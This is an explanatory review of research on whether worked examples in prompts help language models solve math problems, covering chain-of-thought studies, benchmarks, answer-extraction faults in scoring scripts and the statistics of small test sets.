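# In-context learning for mathematical problem solving: whether worked examples help language models, and how to choose them

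## What it means to put worked examples in a prompt, and how the results are scored

In-context learning means adapting a language model to a task through material in its prompt, without changing the model's weights. A language model is a program that takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), assigns a probability to every possible next token, and builds its output one token at a time. The output depends on the prompt, which is the text the model starts from, and on the weights, which are the millions or billions of numbers set during training.

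Brown, Mann and colleagues brought the idea to wide attention in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), using GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights. They described a task in words, added solved examples (typically 10 to 100) and let the model continue the text. On most tasks, accuracy rose with the number of examples, and it rose faster in larger models. They left open whether a model learns something new from the prompt or recognises a pattern from its training. This question matters in mathematics because collecting solved problems takes work, and a model that can already do the algebra may gain nothing from them.

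### One problem, three prompts

The problem to be solved is the target problem. The barest prompt contains nothing else:

```
Problem: A baker fills 4 trays with 12 rolls each and sells
30 rolls. How many rolls are left?
Solution:
```

This is zero-shot prompting. A common variant adds an instruction, in this case the wording that Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, used:

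```
Problem: A baker fills 4 trays with 12 rolls each and sells
30 rolls. How many rolls are left?
Please reason step by step, and put your final answer within \boxed{}.
Solution:
```

The instruction calls for a chain of thought, meaning intermediate reasoning steps written out before the final answer. The `\boxed{}` part is a command in LaTeX, the typesetting language of mathematics. It draws a frame around the answer, and a scoring script can search for it. The remaining option is to put a solved problem in front:

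```
Problem: A grove has 15 trees. After today's planting it has 21.
How many trees did the workers plant?
Solution: The grove had 15 trees and now has 21, so the workers
planted 21 - 15 = 6. The answer is 6.
```

Problem: A baker fills 4 trays with 12 rolls each and sells
30 rolls. How many rolls are left?
Solution:
```

The tree problem is a worked example, which papers also call a demonstration, exemplar or shot. A prompt can contain both examples and instructions, and Cheng and colleagues kept the instruction in every prompt, with or without examples.

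The tree problem needs one subtraction and the baker problem needs a multiplication first, so the example does not supply the method. It does show that a short explanation comes first and that the text ends with "The answer is" and a number. If accuracy goes up, the cause could be the mathematics in the example, writing out the steps, or just the format of the last line. Much of the later research aims to separate these possible causes.

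Early evidence on the value of written steps was mixed. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) trained a model with 6 billion weights on grade-school problems. It solved 20.6% of new problems when it wrote a full solution and 5.2% when it gave the answer directly. In *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) found that generating steps first lowered accuracy on competition problems. Their models got at most 6.9% of those problems right, so the steps were probably too unreliable to help.

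The notation is short. Let $x$ be the target problem and let the candidate pool be a stock of $N$ solved problems, each a pair $(x_i, y_i)$ of problem and solution. The experimenter picks $k$ pairs and puts them before the target, and the model produces an output $\hat{y}$ with probability

$$p_{\mathrm{LM}}\big(\hat{y} \mid (x_1,y_1),\dots,(x_k,y_k),\,x\big).$$

This follows *Topic Coverage-based Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Learning* (Kweon, Kang and colleagues, 2025), except that in mathematics $y_i$ is usually a whole written solution. Zero-shot means $k=0$, few-shot means a handful of examples, and many-shot means dozens to hundreds. The pairs form a sequence, so their order can matter as well as their content.

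The most common way to choose worked examples is similarity retrieval. A separate program turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers, so that texts with related content have similar embeddings. The experimenter then takes the $k$ candidates whose embeddings have the highest cosine similarity to the target's. Kweon and colleagues object that this method ignores the model's existing knowledge, and that the retrieved examples may resemble the target without being very useful.

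### How prompting differs from fine-tuning

The same solved problems could instead be used as training data. Fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights in many small steps so that it assigns higher probability to the solutions in the training set. Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned models on up to 7,500 problems, going through the set 20 times. Brown and colleagues say fine-tuning usually requires thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples for each task.

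The result lasts. A fine-tuned model needs no examples in its prompt afterwards, whereas a model that has just answered a few-shot prompt is the same model as before, and the next request must carry the examples again. That reverses part of the cost advantage. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) rates in-context learning as cheaper in computation because it needs no gradients, the quantities that determine how to change each weight. But the model has to read the examples for every target. Eight examples of 150 tokens each add 1,200 tokens per problem, or about 1.6 million over a test of 1,319 problems. (Software can store and reuse much of that work when the examples are always the same, less so when a retrieval step picks new ones for each target.)

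Prompt length is also limited. GPT-3 could take in 2,048 tokens in all, so Brown and colleagues used at most 100 examples. They reported that few-shot results had so far been much worse than those of the best fine-tuned models. However, fine-tuning on a narrow dataset can teach a model accidental features of the data, and it may then do badly on problems from other sources.

Worked examples change the intermediate values a model computes while reading the prompt, and those values are discarded after the request. In *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022) proposed a closer link between prompting with examples and fine-tuning. They showed that attention, the operation by which a model combines information from different parts of its input, has a mathematical form dual to gradient descent, the procedure behind fine-tuning. On their account, the examples act as an implicit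 fine-tuning that lasts only for the request. They found that the two methods behaved similarly on real tasks, but they framed the theory around pairs of an input and a label, which are very different from worked algebra solutions.

### Base, instruction-tuned and reasoning models

Whether examples help depends heavily on which stages of training a model has been through. A base model has learned only to continue text, so if the prompt contains just a problem, it may solve the problem or write another one. An instruction-tuned model is trained further to follow instructions, so asking it to solve the problem is usually enough. A reasoning model is trained to write a long chain of thought before it answers.

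Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, tested all three types using the same procedure. The models below have about 7 billion weights each and belong to one family, with each built on the one above it. MATH500 is a 500-problem subset of the MATH benchmark. Scores are percentages averaged over repeated runs.

| Model | Type | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
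|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | base | 64.6 | 3.3 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | instruction-tuned | 77.1 | 12.3 | 7.3 |
| OpenThinker-7B | reasoning | 88.3 | 30.5 | 26.0 |

Cheng and colleagues dropped base models after trial runs in which the models repeated themselves or ignored the instruction. Their results therefore leave out the type of model with the most to gain from an example of what the output should look like. Reasoning models are also difficult to test, because their usual output can be much longer than a worked example. In *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026), the small reasoning model Qwen3-1.7B wrote about 18,000 tokens per competition problem, so a three-line example gives it a very different pattern to imitate.

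### The benchmarks

GSM8K is a set of about 8,500 grade-school word problems that Cobbe and colleagues commissioned from human writers. Each takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic to solve. The test portion has 1,319 problems, and the rest come with written solutions, so they are a natural pool from which to choose worked examples. Cobbe and colleagues estimated that under 2% of the problems contain serious errors, so scores in the high nineties leave little room to measure further improvement.

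MATH contains 12,500 problems from American school competitions, 7,500 for training and 5,000 for testing. Hendrycks and colleagues sorted them into seven subjects, from prealgebra to precalculus, and five levels of difficulty. They gave several university students 20 of the problems each, with an hour and no calculator. A student who disliked mathematics scored 40%, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad scored 90%. The largest GPT-3 model, with few-shot prompting, scored 5.2% on the test set.

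AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a contest for strong high-school students. Its organiser, the Mathematical Association of America (MAA), describes a three-hour paper of 15 questions, each with an integer answer from 0 to 999. There have been two papers a year, AIME I and AIME II, which researchers pool into a 30-problem benchmark. The median entrant in 2026 solved 6 of 15. Because the problems and solutions go online, older papers end up in training data. The review *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026) reports that some models can complete half of the AIME 2024 problem statements from memory.

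Frontier models can solve problems far harder than those in these tests. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on November 20, 2026, found with Anthropic's model Claude, and that independent mathematicians confirmed it with several proof-checking programs. Most experiments on worked examples use smaller or older models, partly because of when they were run and partly because a prompt can't raise a score much if it is already near the maximum.

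### From a model's output to a score

To score a model on a benchmark, a script first has to find the final answer in each output, a step called answer extraction. For MATH, Hendrycks and colleagues take the answer from inside the `\boxed{}` command and treat equivalent forms, such as 0.5 and 1/2, as equal. A cruder rule takes the last number in the output. If a model writes that `\boxed{18}` rolls are left from the original 48, that rule records 48 and marks a correct solution wrong. Cheng and colleagues found this fault in commonly used GSM8K scripts. Worked examples that end with the answer make the error rarer, so they can raise a model's score by improving its formatting, which can be mistaken for better reasoning.

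Scores also depend on the decoding settings, which determine how a token is chosen from the model's probabilities. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Sampling draws at random, with a temperature that controls how often less likely tokens are chosen and a cut-off called top-p that excludes the least likely ones. Hochlehnert and colleagues varied the temperature from 0 to 1 across nine models and saw scores change by up to 15 percentage points. Varying top-p changed them by up to 8. For Qwen3 models in their reasoning mode, *DoubtLess* (2026), a paper on efficient reasoning, gives the recommended settings as temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95, so a greedy baseline may understate what such a model can do. A limit on output length can have the same effect. In the *DoubtLess* experiments, 13% of ordinary runs on AIME 2025 hit the limit, compared with 3% on AIME 2024.

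Greedy decoding is attractive because it should produce the same output every time. The *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) notes that the output can still vary in practice. Even a repeatable score is only one measurement on one set of problems.

The size of that set is often the biggest limitation, and the arithmetic is simple. On 30 problems, each is worth $100/30 \approx 3.3$ points. The standard error, roughly how far a score would typically stray if one drew a fresh set of similar problems, is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$ for accuracy $p$ on $n$ problems, a formula that Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends reporting beside every score. For a score of 50% on AIME it gives

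$$\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5 / 30} \approx 0.091,$$

or about 9 points. A 95% confidence interval runs from about 32% to 68%.

| Benchmark | Test problems | Value of one problem (points) | Standard error at 50% (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 5,000 | 0.02 | 0.7 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 0.08 | 1.4 |
| MATH500 | 500 | 0.2 | 2.2 |
| AIME, one year | 30 | 3.3 | 9.1 |

Repeated sampling helps up to a point. Miller splits the variance into a part that comes from which problems are on the test and a part that comes from the model's own randomness. Only the second shrinks when the model answers each problem $K$ times. If the model's chance of success is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across problems, the two parts are $1/12$ and $1/6$, and the standard error becomes

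$$\sqrt{\left(\tfrac{1}{12} + \tfrac{1}{6K}\right)/n}.$$

With 30 problems, averaging eight runs reduces the standard error from 9.1 to 5.9 points, and no number of runs reduces it below 5.3. Randomness between runs alone should still make eight-run averages vary by about 2.6 points. That fits the results in *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation*, where Qwen3-1.7B scored 43.8%, 47.5% and 42.9% on AIME 2024 with three random seeds, the numbers that start the random draws. Hochlehnert and colleagues advise at least ten runs on tests this small.

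Problems that are hard with one prompt tend to be hard with another, so testing two prompts on the same problems gives a more precise estimate of their difference than treating the scores as independent. Miller's paired formula accounts for this. Suppose each prompt is run once on AIME, both score near 50%, and their problem-by-problem results have a correlation of 0.5. The standard error of the difference is again about 9 points, so one prompt would have to beat the other by about 18 points, or five or six problems, for the difference to be distinguishable from chance at the usual 95% level. On GSM8K, with both prompts near 90%, a difference of about 1.6 points would be enough.

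## The first experiments: eight worked examples and one instruction

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) drew attention to worked examples in mathematics with *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They put eight short worked examples before each GSM8K question and gave the prompt to PaLM, a Google base model with 540 billion weights. PaLM solved 56.9% of the questions, compared with 17.9% when the prompt gave only the final answers to the same eight problems. The difference is far larger than the margin of error on GSM8K.

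### Eight examples with written steps

Wei and colleagues wrote the eight solutions by hand and used the same eight for four benchmarks, without tuning the wording first. One solves the tree-planting problem, and none takes more than two steps of arithmetic. In the comparison prompt, each problem was followed only by "The answer is" and a number. Both prompts showed the model what kind of problem to expect and how to end its output, so the 39-point difference comes from the written steps. It doesn't measure the effect of giving examples rather than none, because Wei and colleagues reported no results without examples.

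The previous best score on GSM8K was 55%, from a GPT-3 model that Cobbe and colleagues had fine-tuned and paired with a second model to judge its solutions. PaLM scored slightly higher with no training on the task, though it is about three times as large as GPT-3. Redoing the arithmetic in PaLM's equations with a calculator raised its score to 58.6%.

Smaller models gained much less, or lost accuracy. These are GSM8K scores in percent, with eight examples in every prompt:

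| Model | Weights (billions) | Answers only | With steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 family | 6.7 | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| PaLM | 8 | 4.9 | 4.1 |
| PaLM | 62 | 9.6 | 29.9 |
| LaMDA | 137 | 6.5 | 14.3 |
| GPT-3 family | 175 | 15.6 | 46.9 |
| PaLM | 540 | 17.9 | 56.9 |

Wei and colleagues put the threshold at around 100 billion weights. This is only a rough guide, because the 62-billion-weight PaLM tripled its score while LaMDA, a larger Google model, gained just 8 points. The small models wrote fluent solutions that made no sense, and they often repeated themselves or never gave an answer that a script could extract. Easy problems also left little room for improvement. The largest PaLM scored 94.1% on a set of one-step problems with either prompt.

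The team ran three variations on LaMDA to find out which part of the written solutions mattered. Examples that gave only an equation before the answer scored 5.4%, and examples with a row of dots in place of the steps scored 6.4%. The third variation kept the full solutions but moved them after the answers. It scored 6.1%, about the same as no steps at all, even though the prompt contained all the same mathematics. The examples helped only when they led the model to write its own steps before answering.

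The exact wording mattered less. The model scored 15.5% and 17.6% with solutions to the same eight problems written by two other members of the team, and between 12.6% and 12.7% with three random sets of eight examples from the GSM8K training data. Reordering the examples changed the score by only about 0.4 points.

### One sentence in place of the examples

Four months later, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) tested the missing baseline in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*. They removed the examples and began the model's answer with "Let's think step by step." After the model wrote its reasoning, they sent a second request that added "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is" for the model to complete. Most of their tests used text-davinci-002, an instruction-tuned version of GPT-3. MultiArith is a set of 600 word problems that need more than one operation and are generally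 easier than those in GSM8K.

| Prompt for text-davinci-002 | GSM8K | MultiArith |
|---|---|---|
| No examples, no added sentence | 10.4 | 17.7 |
| 8 examples, answers only | 15.6 | 33.8 |
| Added sentence, no examples | 40.7 | 78.7 |
| 2 examples with steps | 41.3 | 84.8 |
| 8 examples with steps | 48.7 | 93.0 |
| 8 examples with steps, plus the sentence | 51.5 | 92.8 |

The sentence alone gave about 79% of the improvement that eight full examples gave on GSM8K, and 81% on MultiArith. On GSM8K, the difference between the sentence and two examples was within the margin of error, but eight examples beat the sentence by 8 points, which is too much to be chance. PaLM got 69% of the improvement on GSM8K from the sentence alone. Its accuracy rose from 12.5% to 43.0% with the sentence, and to 56.9% with Wei's examples.

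Part of that remaining gap may arise because a worked example shows the model where a solution starts and ends, while a one-sentence instruction doesn't. Kojima and colleagues read the outputs on MultiArith and found that, without examples, the model sometimes reached the right answer, then kept going and changed it to a wrong one. Sometimes it just rephrased the question.

The choice of sentence also made a big difference. On MultiArith, nine sentences that encouraged reasoning scored from 45.7% to 78.7%, and "Let's think step by step" scored highest. "Don't think. Just feel." scored 18.8% and "Abrakadabra!" scored 15.5%, close to the 17.7% with no added sentence.

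Kojima and colleagues also tested worked examples from the wrong subject, placing multiple-choice questions about everyday life, with reasoning, before MultiArith problems. Accuracy was 27.0%, well below what the sentence achieved by itself. The same examples came much closer to the sentence's score on multiple-choice algebra problems, with 31.9% against 33.5% for the sentence and 39.0% for algebra examples. Their answer format matched the algebra problems, and they provided more than half of the gain that algebra examples did.

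### Does an example supply the method?

These results sharpened a question that Brown and colleagues had left open, which was whether a worked example supplies a method or prompts the model to use one it already has. If it supplies the method, an example with a bad method should do a lot of damage. If it only prompts the model, a bad example could work almost as well as a good one, as long as it still shows steps before an answer.

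An early test by Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh (2022), in *Text and Patterns*, replaced the numbers in worked examples with abstract symbols, so that in one example Shawn started with α toys instead of five. Accuracy hardly changed. But the test altered both the example problems and their solutions, so most of the solutions were still correct for the altered problems, as Wang, Min and colleagues (2022) point out in *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*.

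Wang and colleagues went further and rewrote the reasoning in all eight of Wei's examples so that it no longer led to the answer. One of the eight, slightly reworded, looks like this in its valid form:

```
Problem: Leah has 32 chocolates and her sister has 42.
They eat 35. How many are left?
Solution: Together they start with 32 + 42 = 74. They eat 35,
which leaves 74 - 35 = 39. The answer is 39.
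```

The invalid counterpart has the same problem and the same final answer:

```
Problem: Leah has 32 chocolates and her sister has 42.
They eat 35. How many are left?
Solution: Her sister has 42 - 32 = 10 more than Leah. They eat 35,
and 10 + 35 = 45, so 45 - 6 = 39 are left. The answer is 39.
```

The difference between the sisters' amounts doesn't help solve the problem, and nothing in the problem explains the 6. Wang and colleagues tested both versions on 800 GSM8K problems with greedy decoding. They also wrote an irrelevant version, in which the solution to Leah's problem is about the length of Patricia's hair and uses different numbers.

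| Model | Answers only | Valid steps | Invalid steps | Irrelevant steps | Share of gain kept with invalid steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 | 15.4 | 48.5 | 39.5 | 11.0 | 73% |
| text-davinci-003 | 15.2 | 54.5 | 51.5 | 16.2 | 92% |
| PaLM | 15.0 | 37.0 | 31.8 | 16.4 | 76% |
| Flan-PaLM | 21.8 | 63.8 | 64.4 | 64.5 | all of it |

(PaLM's 37.0% with valid steps is far below the 56.9% that Wei and colleagues reported for the largest version, so the two experiments aren't directly comparable.)

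The paper's headline is that invalid examples keep 80–90% of the performance. For text-davinci-002 that is 39.5 as a fraction of 48.5, or 81%, which gives the invalid examples credit for the 15.4% that the model scores without any steps. The share of the gain is a bit lower:

$$\frac{39.5 - 15.4}{48.5 - 15.4} \approx 0.73.$$

Valid reasoning therefore accounted for about a quarter of the gain for this model. The two prompts gave different results on 196 problems, of which the model solved 134 only with the valid examples and 62 only with the invalid ones. The 9-point difference is about five times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

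Still, when text-davinci-002 reached the right answer after reading invalid examples, its reasoning was almost always valid, unlike the reasoning in the prompt. Wang and colleagues conclude that the model had learned to reason about such problems in its original training, and that the examples mainly showed what the output should look like. They add that if we treat invalid reasoning as the task to be learned, the model failed to learn it from eight examples.

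The last two rows of the table fit this account. Flan-PaLM is PaLM with further training on arithmetic problems with written steps, and even the irrelevant solutions did it no harm. An example matters less when training has already covered the task. Cheng and colleagues examined this pattern in much stronger models in 2025.

Critics objected that Wang's tasks were too few and too easy. In response, Schaeffer, Pistunova and colleagues (2023), in *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains*, tested invalid examples on BIG-Bench Hard, 23 tasks that had been difficult for earlier models, including some arithmetic and logic. On average, invalid examples worked almost as well as valid ones and better than answers alone. While writing the invalid versions, the team found mistakes in the published "valid" examples for at least three tasks. In one, −41 became −61 halfway through a calculation, but the final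 answer was still right. The study covers only one model, OpenAI's Codex, and the results varied a lot from task to task.

### Why the content of an example can still matter

Wang's invalid examples remove the logic that connects the steps but keep most of the rest. They use the numbers and people in the problem, every equation in them is arithmetically correct, and seven of the eight end with the correct answer. The eighth ends with 37 golf balls instead of 33.

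Scores fell much further when the example solutions were irrelevant or out of order. With irrelevant solutions, text-davinci-002 scored 11.0%, below its score with no steps at all. Wang and colleagues read 20 of the outputs and found that 15 strayed from the question, often to stock topics such as cats and dogs. The model had learned from the examples that a solution need not be about the problem. With relevant sentences and numbers in a scrambled order, it scored 23.1%.

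False arithmetic in the examples can sharply reduce accuracy. In *Complementary Explanations for Effective In-Context Learning*, Ye, Iyer and colleagues (2022) gave text-davinci-002 examples in which Leah and her sister have 32 + 42 = 62 chocolates and end up with 27. Accuracy on GSM8K problems fell from 57.5% with correct examples to 16.5%, lower than the 26.5% for examples with answers only. The scores move in half-point steps, which suggests a test of around 200 problems, but a 41-point drop is far too large to be chance. A likely explanation is that the model imitated the bad arithmetic or stopped treating the final answer as something to get right. Two base models, OPT and the original GPT-3, kept about half of their gain from correct examples. Leaving out an intermediate result was almost as harmful for text-davinci-002 as getting it wrong, with a score of 29.5% when the examples read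 "32 + 42 =" followed by a blank.

When the model doesn't already have a reliable method, errors in the worked examples can make them useless. In *Can Language Models Perform Robust Reasoning in Chain-of-thought Prompting with Noisy Rationales?*, Zhou, Tao and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-3.5 on addition in base 9, where the digits run from 0 to 8 and 6 + 7 is written 14. It scored 7.2% with no examples and 46.4% with three correct ones. The researchers then inserted false steps into the solutions, leaving the original steps and the final answers unchanged. With about six false steps in each solution, accuracy was 6.0%, slightly lower than with no examples.

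In another version, Zhou and colleagues swapped the correct solutions among the three problems, so that none matched its problem. This prompt scored 34.5% and kept about 70% of the gain. The solutions had to show base-9 addition done properly, even though they didn't have to match their problems very closely. That is hard to explain if examples only set the format.

Wang and colleagues limit their conclusion in the same way. They say that success on problems like those in GSM8K is not enough to show that models learn to reason from examples, since the models could already do much of the reasoning these problems require. They do not rule out such learning, and they call for tests on tasks less familiar to the model. Eight examples is also a small number, and later experiments corrupted the solutions in prompts with 128.

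### Examples with more steps

If the examples set a pattern for the output, the length of their solutions might matter even when all of them are correct. In *Complexity-Based Prompting for Multi-Step Reasoning*, Fu, Peng and colleagues (2022) picked the eight training problems whose solutions had the most steps, counting each line as a step. Their GSM8K examples averaged 9.0 steps, compared with 3.4 for Wei's and 2.8 for a random selection.

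| Eight examples | text-davinci-002 | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Wei's hand-written set | 48.1 | 61.0 |
| Random training problems | 49.7 | 60.4 |
| Training problems with most steps | 55.4 | 66.6 |

The random set is an important control because Wei's examples do not come from GSM8K. Without it, one could attribute the gain to using examples from the same source as the test. The source made little difference on GSM8K but a large one on MathQA, another set of word problems. On MathQA, Codex scored 29.3% with Wei's examples, 40.5% with random MathQA examples and 47.3% with the long ones, so about 11 of the 18 points gained came from the source and 7 from the extra steps.

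Solutions with more steps also make the prompt longer, so Fu and colleagues tried to separate the two effects on 200 problems held back from the GSM8K training data. Eight examples of nine steps each scored 58.5%, while 24 examples of three steps each, also 72 steps in total, scored 51.0%. Eight examples chosen for their length in characters, with fewer steps, scored 57.0%. That is only three problems fewer than the nine-step examples, too small a difference to separate the effect of steps from that of length on GSM8K. The evidence is clearer on MathQA, where the longest examples scored 31.0% and those with the most steps scored 42.5%.

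Fu and colleagues also compared their rule with similarity retrieval, which scored 56.0% on the same 200 GSM8K problems. It solved five fewer problems than their rule, too small a difference to show which is better. Retrieval did much better on MathQA, with 69.5% against 42.5%, but many MathQA questions were near copies of training problems with different numbers. The fixed set requires only eight written solutions, while retrieval requires solutions for the whole candidate pool.

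Small formatting changes had effects of a similar size. As they built up their prompt for the 200 GSM8K problems, Fu and colleagues gained 5.5 points by switching to the long examples and another 4.0 by changing the label "Q:" to "Question:". Long examples still worked better when the researchers changed the separator between steps, for instance from line breaks to full stops or semicolons.

It is less clear why more steps help. The long examples led models to write longer solutions, which may discourage shortcuts. If so, the hardest problems should benefit most, but the paper is inconsistent on this. According to its text, gains were larger on problems with fewer steps. According to a figure caption, the short examples worked better on GSM8K problems of up to three steps, and the long ones worked better on harder problems. The gain also seems to depend on the model. Flan-T5, a Google model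 with 11 billion weights, scored 21.0% on GSM8K whether the examples were long or randomly chosen.

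## The 2025 retest: examples that set the answer format

Wei, Fu and their colleagues measured gains in models released in 2022 or earlier. In a paper published in November 2025, Cheng and colleagues repeated the comparison on instruction-tuned models from 2024 and found that worked examples no longer made most of them more accurate. Some of the apparent benefit of examples on GSM8K came from a fault in the scoring scripts.

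### A correct answer marked wrong

The fault was the last-number rule, which would record 48 rolls instead of 18 in the baker problem. OpenCompass and Open-Instruct, two common software packages for testing models, used this rule on GSM8K. The prompt asked for a boxed answer, but a model with no example to copy may keep writing after the box. Cheng and colleagues show a real case in which the model boxed the correct answer, 6, and the script recorded 12. Their worked examples ended with sentences like "So the answer is \boxed{6}." A model that copied this ending wrote its answer last, so the fault lowered zero-shot scores the most.

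Cheng and colleagues changed the script to read the number inside the box. Their first comparison used Wei's eight examples on GSM8K. Prompts with examples consistently beat the zero-shot prompt under the old rule, but the zero-shot prompt beat all of them after the correction. This comparison is uneven because they corrected only the zero-shot score. Their later comparisons of selection methods are more reliable because they applied the new rule to every prompt.

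The researchers also blanked out parts of the examples, still scoring with the old rule. First they replaced the problems with "xxx", then the reasoning too, and finally the closing phrase "So the answer is". Accuracy fell at each stage, and with everything blanked it returned to the uncorrected zero-shot level. The closing phrase helped even without a problem or reasoning before it, which is good evidence that the examples taught the model how to end its output. The drop from removing the reasoning is harder to interpret, since either worse formatting or worse mathematics could have caused it.

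Extraction errors can lower scores substantially, even for strong models. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) reports that Claude 3 Opus scored 80.2% on GSM8K when a script took the last number as the answer, and 95.5% when people read the answers. GPT-4 Turbo's score rose from 89.8% to 95.2%, so the script caused almost all of the roughly 10-point gap between the two models.

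The last-number rule doesn't always give the lowest score, though. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, scored one set of GSM8K outputs from the model Qwen3-8B in three ways. Taking the last number gave 90.4%, and taking the number after a "####" marker gave 87.9%. A looser rule based on phrases and equals signs gave 54.6%, because it sometimes picked up a number from the middle of the working.

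### Zero-shot against eight examples

For the main comparison, Cheng and colleagues used Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, Meta's Llama 3 series, Google's Gemma 2 and Mistral's Ministral-8B. They ran the full GSM8K and MATH test sets with greedy decoding and kept the instruction to reason step by step in every prompt. The eight examples came from each benchmark's training set, and the team chose them in seven ways:

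| Method | How it chooses the examples |
|---|---|
| Random | At random |
| TopK | Similarity retrieval |
| Complexity-based | Most solution steps, the rule from Fu and colleagues |
| Fast Vote-k | Favours problems that differ from one another |
| MMR | Balances similarity to the target against overlap with examples already chosen |
| DPP | Chooses the whole set at once, as an optimisation problem |
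| EXPLORA | Compares whole sets without using the model's confidence scores |

For most combinations of model, benchmark and method, prompts with eight examples scored about the same as the zero-shot prompt or lower. Llama-3.1-8B scored slightly higher with examples, but Cheng and colleagues attribute this to chance.

Changing the number of examples made little difference. The team tried several numbers up to eight on the versions of Qwen2.5 with 7 and 72 billion weights, and the zero-shot prompt scored highest in most settings. On GSM8K, four or six examples with many steps sometimes scored about 0.2 points higher than the zero-shot prompt, a difference of roughly three problems. On MATH, nearly every prompt with examples scored lower than the zero-shot prompt.

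The MATH scores may be lower because the solutions in the training set are too brief. A model that would otherwise write a long, careful solution may write a shorter one when given eight terse examples. Cheng and colleagues suspected a similar effect with Ministral-8B on GSM8K, where examples seemed to push the model towards oversimplified reasoning.

The team therefore tried better solutions, written by stronger models. One set came from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Max and another from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. R1's solutions are long. To work out how long two people need for a 360-piece puzzle at six pieces a minute, R1 wrote several paragraphs, including a check that it had read the question correctly. The researchers used at most four R1 examples to keep those prompts from becoming much longer than the others.

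Cheng and colleagues gave these examples to Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 72 billion weights. The new examples generally beat the usual eight, and six from Qwen2.5-Max raised the largest model's score on MATH above its zero-shot score. Overall, though, the new examples did little or no better than the zero-shot prompt, and Cheng and colleagues concluded that the models had not learned to check their own work as R1 does.

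### The models that still gained

Three of the weaker models, Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-2-7B and Qwen-7B, did improve substantially with examples. Size alone doesn't explain which models benefit. Qwen2.5-1.5B scored highest with no examples, while Qwen-7B, an older model from the same family with more than four times as many weights, did better with them. Cheng and colleagues suggest that newer models have seen so many step-by-step solutions in training that they no longer need any in the prompt. This fits the earlier result for Flan-PaLM, which did just as well with irrelevant solutions.

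Cheng and colleagues attribute the weaker models' gains to better reasoning, arguing that the new scoring rule removed any advantage from formatting. This is plausible, but some of the gain could still come from formatting. The new rule extracts the answer from a box, which a weak model may omit, and eight examples that each end with a boxed answer would make that omission less common. Counting the outputs without a box for each prompt would help settle the question.

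### Do strong models ignore the examples?

Cheng and colleagues go further and say that strong models tend to ignore worked examples and rely on the instruction. To test this, they corrupted the example solutions by replacing half the tokens with "XXX", shuffling all the words, or replacing every word with "XXX". In the samples they print, the example problems and the instruction stay intact.

In most settings the three Qwen2.5 models lost little accuracy. The largest sometimes did slightly better with half the tokens missing from the examples. Irrelevant solutions had lowered text-davinci-002's score below what it got with no written steps, so bad examples harm these newer models much less.

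A model could ignore nonsensical examples and still use good ones. The intact examples had given these models little or no gain over the zero-shot prompt, so adding noise could hardly reduce it. And if the content of the examples had no effect, solutions from Qwen2.5-Max and R1 should not have done better than the usual ones.

The other evidence comes from attention maps. When a model produces a token, each of its attention heads gives every earlier token a weight, and the weights add up to 1. Cheng and colleagues plotted these weights for one head in the last layer of Qwen2.5-7B on a randomly chosen GSM8K problem. Their appendix shows averages over the heads of each layer. While generating the new solution, the model gave low weights to the examples and higher weights to the target problem and the instruction. A single R1 example received slightly more weight than the usual examples.

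The maps show a rescaled version of each weight $a$:

$$s = 1 + \frac{\max\big(\ln(a + 10^{-7}),\,-15\big)}{15}.$$

The logarithm makes small weights visible, but the plot doesn't show what they add up to. A weight of 0.0001 appears as 0.39, towards the low end of the colour scale. If 1,200 example tokens each had that weight, together they would receive 12% of the head's attention. Information from the examples can also reach the solution indirectly. The target problem comes after the examples, so the values the model computes for it can already reflect what the examples contain, and the model can use those values when it writes the solution. Low weights on the examples are therefore weak evidence that the model ignores them.

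### The same score with different mistakes

The errors that Llama-3.1-8B made on GSM8K are more informative. Cheng and colleagues found 91 problems that it got wrong with both prompts, 92 that it got wrong only zero-shot, and 91 that it got wrong only with eight examples. The full breakdown of the 1,319 problems is:

| | Right with eight examples | Wrong with eight examples |
|---|---|---|
| Right zero-shot | 1,045 | 91 |
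| Wrong zero-shot | 92 | 91 |

The model solved 1,136 problems zero-shot and 1,137 with examples, about 86% either way. Someone who always knew which prompt would work could solve every problem except the 91 shared errors:

$$\frac{1319 - 91}{1319} \approx 93.1\%.$$

The examples changed the outcome on 183 problems, or 14% of the test. Cheng and colleagues found a similar pattern in other models, including Qwen2.5-7B, and suggest that examples subtly change a model's internal activations and its reasoning path.

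But chance alone could produce the 7-point gap between 86% and 93%, so the gap is not good evidence that some problems need examples and others are better without them. Suppose that Llama reliably solves 953 of the problems and has an even chance on the other 366, whichever prompt it gets. Each prompt would then produce 183 errors on average, and about half of these, 91 or 92, would be on problems that the other prompt also gets wrong. These are almost exactly the observed counts. In this scenario, two attempts with the same prompt, plus a perfect judge to pick the better one, would bring the same improvement.

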